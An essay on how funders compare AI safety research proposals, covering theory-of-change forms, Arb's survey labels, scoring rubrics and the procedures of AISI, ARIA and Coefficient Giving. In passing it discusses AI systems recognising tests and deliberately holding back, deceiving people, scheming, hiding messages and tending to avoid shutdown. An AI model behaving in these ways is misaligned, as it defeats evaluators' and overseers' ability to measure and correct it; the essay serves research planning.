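The answers to questions 1 to 4 make up the theory of change, in parts that a reviewer can dispute one at a time. The answers to question 5 show a funder which proposals would fail together, and those to question 6 give it something to check before renewing a grant. The answers must be specific enough for somebody to disagree with. "AI systems may become deceptive" is little use as an assumption because nearly everyone accepts it. "By 2028, AI systems will recognise most of the tests that companies give them" is much better because reviewers can put different probabilities on it and later find out who was right.

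### What the Shallow Review records

The annual survey by Arb Research resembles a set of completed forms, though each covers a whole agenda rather than a single proposal. A typical entry has a summary, a theory of change, some researchers' names, the funders, and any critiques that Arb found. Arb adds three labels: the general approach, the "target case", and the "orthodox problems" that the agenda would affect if it succeeded. Although entries include critiques, no field covers what result would count against the agenda (question 6).

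The target case is the most useful label for a funder. It comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo and describes how difficult a version of the alignment problem an agenda is meant to address. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, deceive people without having practised, and hide messages in their output. In the optimistic case, a system's written reasoning reflects its real reasoning, its goals are short-term, deception is hard for it, and several other things go well. "Pessimistic" covers everything in between. Arb Research puts the reverse engineering of neural networks in the worst-case group, and the routine tuning of AI systems in a group its entries label "average".

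The word "average" is misleading because Arb's definitions have no "average" case, only an optimistic one, which requires six favourable assumptions to hold together. If each were 80 per cent likely and they were independent, all six would hold about 26 per cent of the time. They probably aren't independent, so the true probability could be a good deal higher, but a reviewer who takes "average" to mean the most likely outcome has misread the label.

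Arb explains in *Methodology* how it compiled the survey. The team searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and added everything by about 120 AI safety researchers, a year of posts from two specialist forums, and items from conference pages and Twitter. Software collected more than 3,000 links, and a language model filtered them and assigned them to agendas. This process missed things systematically, so people then went through the filtered links by hand. The team also had an AI system try to revise the classification to fit the papers, but was unimpressed by the results. Ten friends in the field read a draft of about 80 pages, and Arb then asked 50 technical researchers to quickly check the parts they knew best.

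The survey is more useful for finding work than for judging it. The labels are Arb's best guesses. The team mostly captured work that already produces papers, and it admits that its coverage of critiques is probably very poor. Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the agendas, also paid for the survey. Reviewers missed some errors too. After publication, a member of AE Studio, a company whose research has its own entry, reported that the titles given for three of its outputs were not real and that a listed critique of its work did not exist.

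A theory of change can also be frank about its assumptions and still not help much. The one for steering in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) is unusually frank. It consists almost entirely of assumptions, including that dangerous capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment and that AI systems do not develop goals of their own in training. But the same text appears word for word in the entry on *Inoculation prompting* (2025), which covers a different technique. Steering adjusts a system's internal activity while it runs, whereas inoculation prompting involves asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that the system doesn't become more inclined to misbehave in general. A funder choosing between them needs to know what each one assumes that the other does not, and can't learn this from identical text.

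### Counting the problems an agenda would solve

Arb labels each agenda with the problems it might help to solve, so a funder could be tempted to count the agendas for each problem. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 13 problems with these counts. Goals that a system learns in training and then misapplies in new situations have the most agendas, with 29, followed by the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, with 26. Corrigibility, meaning a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, has only six.

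The list's origin is a reason for caution before concluding from it that corrigibility is neglected or that an agenda with many labels is worth more than one with few. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, published the list in 2023 as *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, and under each problem he explained how his own programme, Safeguarded AI, would deal with it. He would avoid the difficulty of specifying human values by specifying only the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, and he would build in a timer instead of a shutdown button.

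Arb Research links five of the 13 problems to "guaranteed-safe AI", the agenda to which Dalrymple's programme belongs. It links two to reverse engineering and one to the supervision of strong AI systems by weaker ones. One of the leaders of guaranteed-safe AI drew up the list, so that agenda's high count is unsurprising. The labels also don't show how much work remains. When a reader doubted that Dalrymple's formal proofs could cope with a realistic model of the world, Dalrymple replied that he did not expect existing methods to scale well, and that finding a suitable modelling framework was the hard part.

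The list leaves out some dangers, such as a terrorist using an obedient AI system to design a pathogen, so a count based on its 13 problems would undervalue tests for that ability. Some items on the list are problems only for people who hold a particular model. One is that a "pivotal process", a drastic action to prevent an AI catastrophe, may need plans too complex for people to check. This problem's tally is zero, which looks like a serious gap to anyone who thinks such an action will be necessary, but not to someone who expects regulation and gradual improvements to be enough.

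The tallies also depend on how Arb divides up the field. Testing AI systems has a dozen entries and Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory has one, so any problem related to testing has more chances to be counted. The website labels the problems "noncanonical". A funder who still wants to count could use two lists, written by people with different models of the problem, and check whether the agendas' order changes.

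### Earlier attempts at a common form

In 2020, Evan Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, compared 11 proposals for using the machine learning methods of the time to build safe advanced AI. He discussed each under four criteria. *Outer alignment* is about whether people would like what a system did if it pursued its training objective. *Inner alignment* is about whether training would produce a system that pursued that objective. *Training competitiveness* is about whether a developer could train a system this way without falling behind its rivals. *Performance competitiveness* is about whether the finished system would be capable enough that people would not turn to a less safe one.

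One proposal Hubinger compared was "microscope AI", in which developers train a system to make predictions, never let it act, and study its internal workings to find out what it has learned. Outer alignment is hardly an issue, because the system does not pursue anything in the world. The main doubt is performance competitiveness, because people would have to use the knowledge themselves while rivals let their systems act. The comparison helped readers see where each plan was weakest, but Hubinger did not add up scores or name a winner.

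The criteria suit complete plans for building an AI system, but most proposals now before funders are for a component, such as a test or a detector. A hacking test, for example, cannot sensibly be graded on inner alignment. Hubinger himself moved to a more general form in 2021, the "training story", in which a developer states what kind of system the training should produce and why it would produce that kind rather than another.

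Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed something closer to the six questions in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wanted researchers to attach a sheet to each paper explaining how the work would reduce the risk of existential catastrophe and describing a future scenario in which it would matter. Researchers would also tick boxes to admit weaknesses, such as dependence on strong theoretical assumptions or on reliable human supervisors. In a separate section, they would assess whether the work would improve safety more than it improved AI systems' general abilities, since research that does both may bring the danger closer. Some authors used the sheet, but it never became a general requirement for publication.

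Surveys like Arb's now set out some of the assumptions behind the field's research agendas, and funders ask applicants directly for a theory of change. For individual AI systems, the nearest successor is the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations as part of a safety case. They would have development stop if an assumption lacks a good justification. A research funder also needs to know about doubtful assumptions but has no reason to be so strict, because a doubtful assumption may be exactly what needs investigating.

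### Different ways of producing knowledge

Completed forms make proposals look more alike than they are. Question 6 calls for a finding that should lower a proposal's standing, but what counts as a finding varies between agendas. Adam Shimi, who worked on this problem at the AI safety company Conjecture, calls a way of producing knowledge an *epistemic strategy*. Experimental scientists build a model, make a prediction and test it. Engineers try something, see how it fails and repair it. Both need access to what they study, but Shimi observed in 2021 that alignment researchers were working on a technology that did not exist yet. Researchers can now observe some of the failures that were hypothetical then, but they still can't experiment on systems far more capable than today's.

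Some researchers therefore use other strategies, particularly proof. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most possible goals give an ideal agent a reason to keep its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. An experiment in which one AI system accepts shutdown does not refute this, because the theorem is about most goals, not all. Better objections would be that the proof contains a mistake, that real environments lack the symmetries, or that training doesn't select goals in anything like the way they are counted in the theorem.

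Shimi thinks a strategy can work well in one field and badly in another. Physicists fitting a formula to data often guess that a simple one will work, such as a constant or an exponential, and they are often right. He thinks the same guess would usually fail for social processes or for what advanced machine learning systems compute. He denies that this makes truth relative to a field, since his claim is only about which methods find the truth.

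Reviewers should ask for different evidence from different agendas. For a capability test, they can ask whether a second team got the same score. For an account of a circuit inside a neural network, they can ask what happened when the researchers altered the circuit. For a theorem, they need one person to check the proof and another, often with different skills, to check whether its conditions resemble those of real systems. Arb's "general approach" label roughly indicates which kind of evidence to expect, because it distinguishes between engineering, the study of behaviour, the study of internal algorithms, and mathematics or philosophy.

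Researchers may choose a standard of evidence their own work can't fail. A reviewer can reduce this risk by having someone outside the agenda answer question 6 as well, and by asking why the strategy should work on this particular problem.

### Two proposals on one form

In a hypothetical example, two teams submit proposals for the same amount of money. One wants to build a test of hacking ability, and the other wants to prove a theorem about when an AI system that behaves safely in training will also behave safely elsewhere.

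| Question | Test of hacking ability | Theorem about learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harm | Criminals, or an AI system acting alone, break into hospitals and power networks | A system behaves well in training and harmfully in new situations |
| 2. Assumptions about AI systems | The practice tasks resemble real attacks, and the testers can bring out the system's full ability | Learning systems of very different designs obey the same mathematical laws |
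| 3. Result | A score on 50 simulated networks | A proof that training under stated conditions limits unsafe behaviour on new inputs |
| 4. User and decision | A company deciding whether to release a system | Other theorists at first, and later engineers choosing a training method |
| 5. Worthless if | Systems recognise the test and hold back, or companies ignore the score | Dangerous systems arrive before anyone can apply the theorem, or no practical training method meets its conditions |
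| 6. Finding against it | A second team gets a far higher score from the same system by giving it better tools | After two years the theorem still doesn't cover any network in use, or a system meets its conditions and does something that people consider unsafe |

The assumptions in the middle column follow Barnett and Thiergart, who say the core assumptions of AI evaluations include the validity of practice tasks, adequate "elicitation" of capabilities, and comprehensive threat modelling, meaning that the testers have thought of all the important ways a system could cause harm. In 2024 they judged that many such assumptions could not yet be well justified. Arb concedes a related weakness, describing capability tests as drawing a few samples from an enormous range of possible behaviour.

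*Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes a case similar to the one for the theorem. A system can do well on the objective it was trained on and still act unsafely elsewhere, for instance when its inputs change, when an attacker finds the worst possible prompt, or when the reward was badly specified. If researchers understood what controls such failures, developers might be able to prevent them. Kosoy's agenda is related to this proposal but more ambitious, and Arb Research's entire theory of change for it is "Fix formal epistemology to work out how to avoid deep training problems". A reviewer would need to ask Kosoy many more questions before filling in the right-hand column.

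The two teams disagree about how far anyone can rely on behaviour. The testers need a system's performance on a sample of tasks to be a fair guide to what it can do, while the theorists started work because they think good behaviour on a sample guarantees very little. Reviewers can use the form to find the source of their own disagreement, though it doesn't settle the one between the teams. One reviewer may rank the test higher because they expect dangerous systems within three years, which leaves little time for the theorem (question 5 of the theorem proposal). Another may rank the theorem higher because they have seen systems recognise tests (question 5 of the test proposal). They can then argue about dates and test results, where evidence may help.

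The form also guards against treating evidence against one proposal as evidence for the other. If most new systems turned out to recognise tests, the hacking test would lose much of its value, but the theorem would be no closer to covering a real network, so both proposals could be poor investments.

### When applicants write to suit the form

The main weakness of any such form is that applicants will write whatever the funder seems to want. They can do so without lying, because many researchers choose a subject that interests them and work out afterwards how it might reduce harm, and a broad subject has many possible uses. In 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher now at Google DeepMind, listed about twenty theories of how interpretability could help. An applicant can propose the same experiments to two funders, telling one that the work could help detect deception and the other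 that it could help remove knowledge about pathogens.

A completed form is therefore weak evidence that the applicant's work depends on the stated theory. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that regulators cannot use a completed documentation checklist to establish that the evidence supports a claim. It recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, people contest the assumptions, or an institution's incentives threaten credible review. The last condition nearly always applies to grant applications.

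Reviewers can test the link between a proposal's assumptions and its work plan by supposing that one assumption is false and asking what the team would do differently. If the hacking testers learned that systems hold back during tests, they would have to redesign the tasks or look for signs of deliberate underperformance. If the interpretability applicant learned that no AI system knew anything useful about pathogens and the work plan stayed the same, pathogens were not the reason for the work. The research may still be good, but the funder should assess it under the theory that does explain the plan.

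Applicants can easily evade Question 6 by naming something that will never happen, such as a proof that interpretability is impossible. A funder can ask them how likely they think the finding is to emerge during the grant. If the answer is 1 per cent, the funder will probably learn nothing from it, while 25 per cent means the applicant has taken a real risk. Some applicants will inflate this number too, so the funder should record it and revisit it when the team asks for more money.

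The funder's own staff could also fill in the form from the proposal and send it to the applicant for correction, which takes away the applicant's chance to write persuasively. Arb does much the same when it drafts entries and asks specialists to check them. At Arb's rate of about two hours an entry, 200 proposals would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one person's time, so most funders could do this only for a shortlist, which they would have to draw up from the applicants' own accounts.

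A funder who is impressed by a neat theory of change will also tend to reject applicants who admit they don't have one yet. This is a particular problem in mathematical theory, where "other theorists at first" may be the only truthful answer to question 4. Reviewers should accept "we don't know" there and lower their estimate of the benefit, as they would for any other uncertain step, because otherwise applicants will learn to invent a user.

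## Choosing criteria, and how far they should bind the decision

A funder that knows what each proposal assumes still needs criteria for comparing the proposals, and must decide how far those criteria should bind its decision. The criteria can determine the outcome, as marks do in an exam, or serve as a checklist for someone who then uses their own judgement. Three large funders of AI safety research have published enough about their procedures to show how much approaches can differ.

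### The Alignment Project

AISI, the UK institute that runs the Alignment Project, took applications for the project's first round between 30 July and 10 September 2025. It received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and gave grants to 60.

The first stage therefore eliminated about seven applications in eight, and the second only two in five of those that remained. Reviewers had little information at the first stage. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants up to 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget, and let them list five earlier pieces of work. The planned timetable gave reviewers a week. AISI later called the level of interest extraordinary, so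 it probably hadn't expected so many applications.

Reviewers used five criteria at this stage. Most of them require some view about AI risk as well as a view about the proposal.

| Criterion | What AISI looks for | What a reviewer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the fund's aims and preferably its listed priorities | The listed priorities bear on the real danger |
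| Feasibility | Clear aims and methods, and a realistic timetable and budget | Very little about AI risk |
| Innovation | A new approach that goes beyond incremental improvement | Steady improvement of existing methods will not be enough |
| Actionability | Tangible outputs and a route by which people will use them | Companies or regulators will act on the result in time |
| Team capability | Relevant expertise, a track record and a justified budget | Success in earlier work predicts success in this work |

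Relevance is the criterion with the most unstated assumptions. AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the fund to two challenges: preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they attempt to, and designing systems that don't attempt them. Both concern misaligned systems. The hypothetical test of hacking ability in the previous section would do badly on this criterion, however good it was, because it measures a danger without preventing it and is partly about human criminals. The hypothetical theorem about safe behaviour in new situations would do well.

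AISI's guidance doesn't include weights for the criteria, and weights can decide the result. Suppose a reviewer marks both proposals out of five on each criterion. In the order of the table, the hacking test gets 2, 5, 2, 5 and 4, and the theorem gets 5, 2, 5, 1 and 4. With equal weights, the test wins 18 to 17. If innovation counts double, the theorem wins 22 to 20, and if feasibility counts double, the test wins 23 to 19. A reviewer could defend any of these weightings. Someone who thinks present methods will fail on stronger systems has a reason to give innovation more weight, and someone who expects dangerous systems soon has a reason to prefer work that is certain to finish.

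AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", a specialist who spent four weeks helping them improve the proposal's theory of change, plan and budget. This helps good researchers who are poor at writing applications, or who come from fields such as economics and have never written about AI safety. But a coached proposal is weaker evidence of what the applicants themselves understand, and it may drift towards the sponsor's model of the problem.

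Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals in depth. A moderation board, which in British research funding usually compares reviewers' scores across proposals and deals with inconsistencies, then considered them. The sponsors did not make the final decision. AISI promised "pre-defined selection criteria" for this stage but did not list them in the guidance, and it let each organisation in the funding coalition score proposals by its own criteria. Applicants therefore knew much more about how proposals would be shortlisted than about how the funded ones would be chosen.

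AISI originally planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026. By August it had announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants, so there is no second set of criteria to compare with the first. The roughly 700 applicants who were rejected at the first stage also lost the chance to use the published criteria to improve their proposals and reapply, which is one of the main benefits of publishing criteria.

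### Looking for "spikes" at ARIA

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, gives much more power to one person. Each programme has a director who sets the objective, takes part in the reviews and chooses the projects.

ARIA (2024) tells reviewers to expect proposals that "spike", meaning they are outstanding on some criteria and weak on others. Reviewers score each criterion, then give the whole proposal a score that isn't the sum or average of the others. The theorem in the example above totals 17 and a dull proposal with 4 on every criterion totals 20, but an ARIA reviewer could still put the theorem first because of its two fives. The criterion scores remain useful because a colleague can see why the reviewer favours the theorem and ask whether its 1 for actionability is a fatal weakness or normal for early-stage mathematics.

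Applicants begin with a concept paper of up to three pages, and ARIA either encourages them to write a full proposal or tells them that one would probably not be competitive. The director and at least three other experts, two from outside ARIA, review the full proposals and meet to discuss each one. The reviewers score proposals but do not rank them, and no reviewer can advance or reject an applicant. The director then writes down "a hypothesis of the optimal programme portfolio" and defends it at a selection meeting. ARIA's chief executive approves the final list.

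The director chooses projects as a set because the value of one proposal can depend on the others. Two teams may each deserve a high score for the same idea, but funding one makes the other less valuable. A modest proposal to build software may become valuable if three other projects need it. Reviewers who score proposals one at a time cannot take this into account.

ARIA adapted the procedure for part of Safeguarded AI, the programme built on David Dalrymple's plan for formal safety proofs. At the start, ARIA could drop a proposal for poor quality only if the director and a technical member of staff both rejected it independently. In the final phase, the director and reviewers met the shortlisted applicants and discussed the new work's technical merits and how it would be governed. The director then recommended a single recipient.

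The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the director's own model of the problem. Reviewers who think the programme rests on a mistake can say so in their scores, but they cannot stop it. At the selection meeting, colleagues check whether the review was fair and the projects suit the programme's objective, not whether the objective is sound. The agency can therefore back an odd idea that a committee would have watered down, which helps if the director is right, but otherwise the projects may all fail together, especially when one recipient gets all the money.

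### What Coefficient Giving decided before anyone applied

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical AI safety research in early 2025 and planned to spend about $40 million. Applicants started with an expression of interest of only 300 words, which was enough because the funder had already decided much of what it wanted. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a reference guide to the call, describes 21 research areas, with example projects and conditions for most of them. The funder starred its eight favourites and put a dagger beside two areas where it would set a high bar, advising applicants who had a choice to avoid those two.

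The conditions within each area narrowed the field further. One starred area was the search for "jailbreaks" and other inputs that make an AI system break its developer's rules. Eligible proposals had to concern cases in which the system competently pursues a goal it should not have. Misunderstanding a request or making something up did not count, because the funder expected such errors to disappear as systems improved. The funder also preferred inputs that cause misbehaviour by accident to inputs written to cause it.

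Both preferences make sense if the main danger is a capable system with bad goals. A reviewer who worries more about terrorists would reverse the second, and one who expects accidents from unreliable systems in hospitals or power stations would reject the first. A proposal for an alternative to "adversarial training" (training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour) had to improve the AI system itself. Adding a second system to monitor it was not eligible there, although the same call included work on monitors in another area. The test of hacking ability fits none of the 21 areas well, so probably no one would have proposed it, and no reviewer would have had to reject it.

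Open Philanthropy wrote in its account of how it works that choosing focus areas "may well be the most important" decision, and that its visible interest in a cause strongly affected which opportunities it found there. Calls for proposals also affect which opportunities a funder finds, on a smaller scale. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) reports that Jake Mendel, a former colleague at Coefficient, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals. Mendel writes calls, suggests agendas to promising researchers and steers applicants towards more ambitious versions of their plans.

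When a call for proposals is detailed, applicants waste less time on hopeless ideas, and anyone who disagrees with the funder can see exactly where. But mistakes in the call are hard to detect. Although a funder can check whether rejected proposals succeeded with other funding, it has no list of the proposals that nobody wrote because the call didn't mention their subjects. This matters more when the funder supplies most of the philanthropic money in the field, since researchers then have good reason to choose their subjects from its list.

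The two areas marked with daggers were new, more transparent designs for AI systems and conceptual work on the risks themselves. Conceptual work might have corrected the assumptions behind the rest of the list, but the funder was cautious because it considered such work extremely difficult to do well. The funder also made room for unfamiliar ideas by listing "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems as a separate area. Applicants in that area still had to explain how they would deal with "scheming", in which a system hides its real goals from people, so they had to accept at least that part of the funder's model.

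### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders in this field use three other criteria to choose areas. *Importance* is how much solving a problem would help, *tractability* is how far extra resources would advance the solution, and *neglectedness* is how few resources the problem already receives. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, said at a 2017 conference that the organisation had spent its first few years looking for causes that combined all three (transcript, Open Philanthropy 2017).

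The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed definitions that make the criteria more than a checklist. In words, they multiply as follows:

(benefit ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

The factors stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Their middle terms cancel, which leaves the benefit per extra dollar. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for one can offset high values for the other two. This is appropriate, since an enormous problem that nobody can do anything about is a poor use of money.

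An example with invented figures shows how much the result depends on a model of the problem. Two reviewers consider tests of AI systems' hacking ability. They agree that preventing all AI-assisted break-ins would be worth 1,000 units, so solving 1 per cent of the problem is worth 10. The first reviewer thinks that 10 per cent more money for testing would solve 2 per cent of the problem, or 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent increase. She puts current spending at $50 million, so another $1 million is a 2 per cent increase. She therefore estimates the benefit at 10 × 0.2 × 2, or 4 units.

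The second reviewer believes that the most dangerous systems will recognise the tests and hold back, so he thinks the same increase would solve only a tenth as much, which makes the second factor 0.02. He also counts testing inside the AI companies, which brings his estimate of current spending to $500 million, so $1 million adds only 0.2 per cent. His answer is 10 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.04 units. The reviewers differ by a factor of 100 even though they agree about the importance of the problem and may also agree about the team, its plan and its budget.

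The gap could have been wider if they had also disagreed about importance. A reviewer judging importance needs to know which harms are likely and how bad they would be. Judging tractability requires some idea of what would prevent the harm, since more papers or higher test scores are progress only if they help prevent it.

Assessing a problem's neglectedness requires deciding which existing work counts towards solving it. For example, 500 or more people at AI companies tune AI systems. If tuning is what will keep powerful systems safe, controlling their goals is one of the least neglected problems in the field. But if tuning only teaches systems to behave well while people are watching, this work doesn't address the problem, which is then highly neglected.

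Neglectedness can also mislead a funder who has correctly measured how neglected an area is. Other funders may have examined the area and found nothing worth supporting. Open Philanthropy itself warned that someone with only a superficial knowledge of a field will tend to choose projects that others already fund or have rejected for good reasons. Work that is useless below a certain size may also be an exception to the usual argument for neglected problems, that the first dollars do the most good. A small grant towards an experiment that needs a huge amount of computing power may achieve nothing.

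The three criteria suit broad areas better than individual proposals, because an excellent team can do more in a crowded area than a mediocre one in an empty area. Some funders therefore assess neglectedness by asking whether a project would go ahead without their grant. AISI's Challenge Fund, which makes awards of up to £200,000, wants research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*Grants*). This is easier to investigate than the spending of a whole field, though much of the evidence comes from applicants, who have an incentive to say they need the money. ARM Fund, a small fund for reducing AI risk, considers how much additional money a project could use well (*Our grantmaking process*), since a researcher who does good work with $100,000 might have no good use for several million.

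### Jason Green-Lowe's case for written rubrics

The procedures at AISI and ARIA are unusually formal for this field. In June 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued that the main philanthropic funders of AI safety work judge applications by intuition and should adopt written criteria with scores. He had a grievance, because he had run the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws and closed after several of these funders turned it down. He also had relevant experience, having helped for five years to run grant competitions for homeless services in about 30 American counties.

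Applicants in those competitions could see in a written rubric what would earn points. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many homes as promised, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them increase their income. Where a result couldn't be counted, the organisers described it in detail and independent judges decided whether each part was present. The organisers then averaged the judges' ratings, ranked the applications and published the scores.

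Green-Lowe contrasted this with the letters he received about his own organisation. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had doubts about the centre's "political aptitudes" and that its lobbying record was not strong enough, but gave no scores and named no standard that the centre had failed to meet. The funder published six considerations for grants in AI governance, such as the applicant's track record and strategic judgement, but said it weighed them "holistically". Green-Lowe could connect its letter to at most three of them. Longview Philanthropy told him only that it had found more promising opportunities.

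Green-Lowe mainly argues that people who don't write down their criteria cannot tell whether they are following them. A grantmaker who used to be a researcher may favour research because it is familiar, while sincerely believing that the reason is impact. Written criteria also give outsiders something to criticise. One foundation had published its scoring, so Green-Lowe could object that it gave five times as many points for having disabled people in its grantees' leadership as for showing that a project was needed. He would let a funder overrule the total score, provided that someone wrote down why.

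He estimated that Open Philanthropy could develop such rubrics for about $600,000 a year, or roughly half a per cent of what it gave to AI governance. That seems affordable, but it is harder to know whether the rubrics would measure the right thing. In Green-Lowe's earlier work, the purpose of the money was to house people, so counting the homes provided measured success directly. He suggests that AI funders could count meetings, papers, videos or laws per dollar, but apart from some laws, these are only distantly connected to preventing a catastrophe. He admits that funders get very little feedback about which AI governance grants worked, which is as good a reason to distrust the weights in a new rubric as it is to distrust the funders' intuitions.

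### What the funders say in reply

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that applicants would tailor their work to the scoring. An advocacy group judged by its number of meetings with congressional staff could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to increase it. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that nobody objects to hygiene inspections on the grounds that restaurants know in advance they must wash the dishes. The comparison works for conditions worth meeting for their own sake, such as keeping honest accounts or publishing the code. It works less well for quality, because somebody has to judge how good a meeting was, which brings back the discretion that the rubric was supposed to remove.

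A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants, replied that he didn't think any functional fund had formal criteria. The Alignment Project and many ordinary foundations do use them, for at least part of their decisions. His better point was that his fund deliberately employs people with different principles. A single rubric would require them to agree on weights, and therefore on much of a model of the problem, before they could fund anything. Each manager could still publish a personal set of criteria, as Green-Lowe proposed for such cases.

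The amount of analysis a grant needs also depends on its size. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant has been about $40,000, compared with more than $5 million at GiveWell, a charity evaluator known for its detailed calculations. An analysis that would be negligent for a $5 million grant may be adequate for a $40,000 one. Staff at the fund have also pointed out that nobody can run randomised trials of ways to prevent human extinction, and that it is sometimes unclear whether a project would do good or harm.

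Another of the fund's managers had once suggested a common unit, the "micro-doom", which is a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe. A project that lowered the probability by 0.01 percentage points would be worth 100 micro-dooms. He later gave up on the idea because he came to think that such estimates are very hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on qualitative judgement. Green-Lowe thinks that they should try anyway, and that a rough number is usually better than none. If grantmakers can't get within a factor of ten, he adds, they should stop choosing between projects and fund everything plausible in the most effective category, which he believes is advocacy. But they would need the same kind of estimate to know which category is most effective.

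Staff shortages may explain more than any principle does. Hazell guesses that between 30 and 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, and expects them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026. At Coefficient he regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or fail because nobody had time to evaluate them. An applicant who receives a vague rejection for this reason might wrongly infer that the funder found a fault in the proposal. Funders could at least tell applicants, in one line and without a rubric, whether they rejected a proposal on its merits, because it didn't suit that funder, or for lack of time.

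### The case for one informed grantmaker

The strongest defence of discretion is Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy on "hits-based giving". Karnofsky reasons from expected value that a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is equal to one with a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, and suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves. Karnofsky's examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill.

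If most of the good comes from a few unusual grants, a procedure should above all avoid screening those out. Karnofsky therefore would not require strong evidence, a high chance of success or expert agreement, since an idea that met these conditions would probably have other funders already. He also didn't want staff to favour grants that were easy to justify to outsiders. The best case for a grant might depend on years of conversations that nobody could summarise in a few pages, and a grantmaker who had to persuade a panel would be tempted to choose a grant that was easier to explain.

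This is an argument for letting one informed person decide, rather than a committee or a score sheet. That person should know the subject, the literature and the people extremely well, or trust someone who does. Karnofsky kept importance, neglectedness and tractability as criteria, but also asked how much good a project would do if everything went right and how much damage it would do if it was misguided. The reasoning is similar to the case for pursuing an idea without believing it.

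Coefficient's first grant to the training programme now called MATS illustrates the appeal. In 2019 Coefficient gave it $250,000, when it was a side project by some people connected with Stanford. The project had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and might have scored badly on AISI's criterion of team capability. According to Coefficient's chief executive, quoted by Hazell, MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

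Such stories are weak evidence for the method, because funders and historians remember the grants that succeeded. To judge the method, they would need to know how many similar side projects led nowhere, and how often a more formal procedure would have backed the winners. Failure isn't very informative either. A grantmaker whose grants succeed one time in ten has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing ten failures in a row, and one whose grants succeed one time in a hundred has about a 90 per cent chance, so after ten failures their employer still can't be confident which kind it has. Even a success may be hard to recognise in AI safety, whereas an investor in start-ups can wait to see which ones make a profit.

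The analogy with investment also fails where a grant can do harm. A venture capitalist can lose no more than the money invested, but a safety grant might speed up the development of dangerous systems or give a company a respectable-looking test to hide behind. The ARM Fund says it is open to projects with a high risk of failure but tries to screen out those with a high enough probability of serious harm. So one enthusiastic expert may be enough reason to accept a risk of failure, but when the risk is serious harm, it makes more sense to give someone who is not enthusiastic the power to object.

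In practice the two camps differ less than they seem to. The ARM Fund's managers disagree about what makes AI dangerous, but they use a shared, published list of considerations as a guide. It includes the theory of change, the track record, the chance of a large success and what the fund would learn. Each manager decides how much each item matters. A lead assessor writes an assessment and gives the application a single score between −5 and +5, and other managers may add their own scores. The fund approves grants whose average score exceeds a threshold of about 2.5 to 3.

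Karnofsky wanted every grant to have reasons. Staff at Open Philanthropy recommended grants in internal documents, and other people prepared the public explanation later, so that the need to explain would not influence the choice. Green-Lowe would let a funder overrule its rubric if it explained why in writing, and ARIA's directors have to justify choices they don't make by formula. The three differ mainly on whether a funder must score each criterion and how much of the reasoning applicants should see.

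A grantmaker who wants to keep discretion can still publish the model of the problem that guides their decisions. *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* does this in a few paragraphs. Its author expects superintelligent systems to be unaligned by default, thinks unaligned ones would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and so looks for projects that could delay or avert them. These include technical work ambitious enough to apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. From this, a researcher who builds tests for present-day chatbots can tell that they should seek funding elsewhere, and a critic can see which premise to dispute. Both would learn less from a rubric that awarded up to 10 points for "impact".

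### Conflicts of interest and money from AI companies

AI safety is a small field, and the people who understand an agenda best often work on it or are friends with those who do. ARIA has the clearest rule on such conflicts of interest. A programme director with a real or apparent conflict must leave the decision to another director and may not see the proposal, and external reviewers must pass a conflict check. The rule deals well with money and friendship, but it doesn't cover attachment to a theory, which is harder to see and which ARIA to some extent expects its directors to have.

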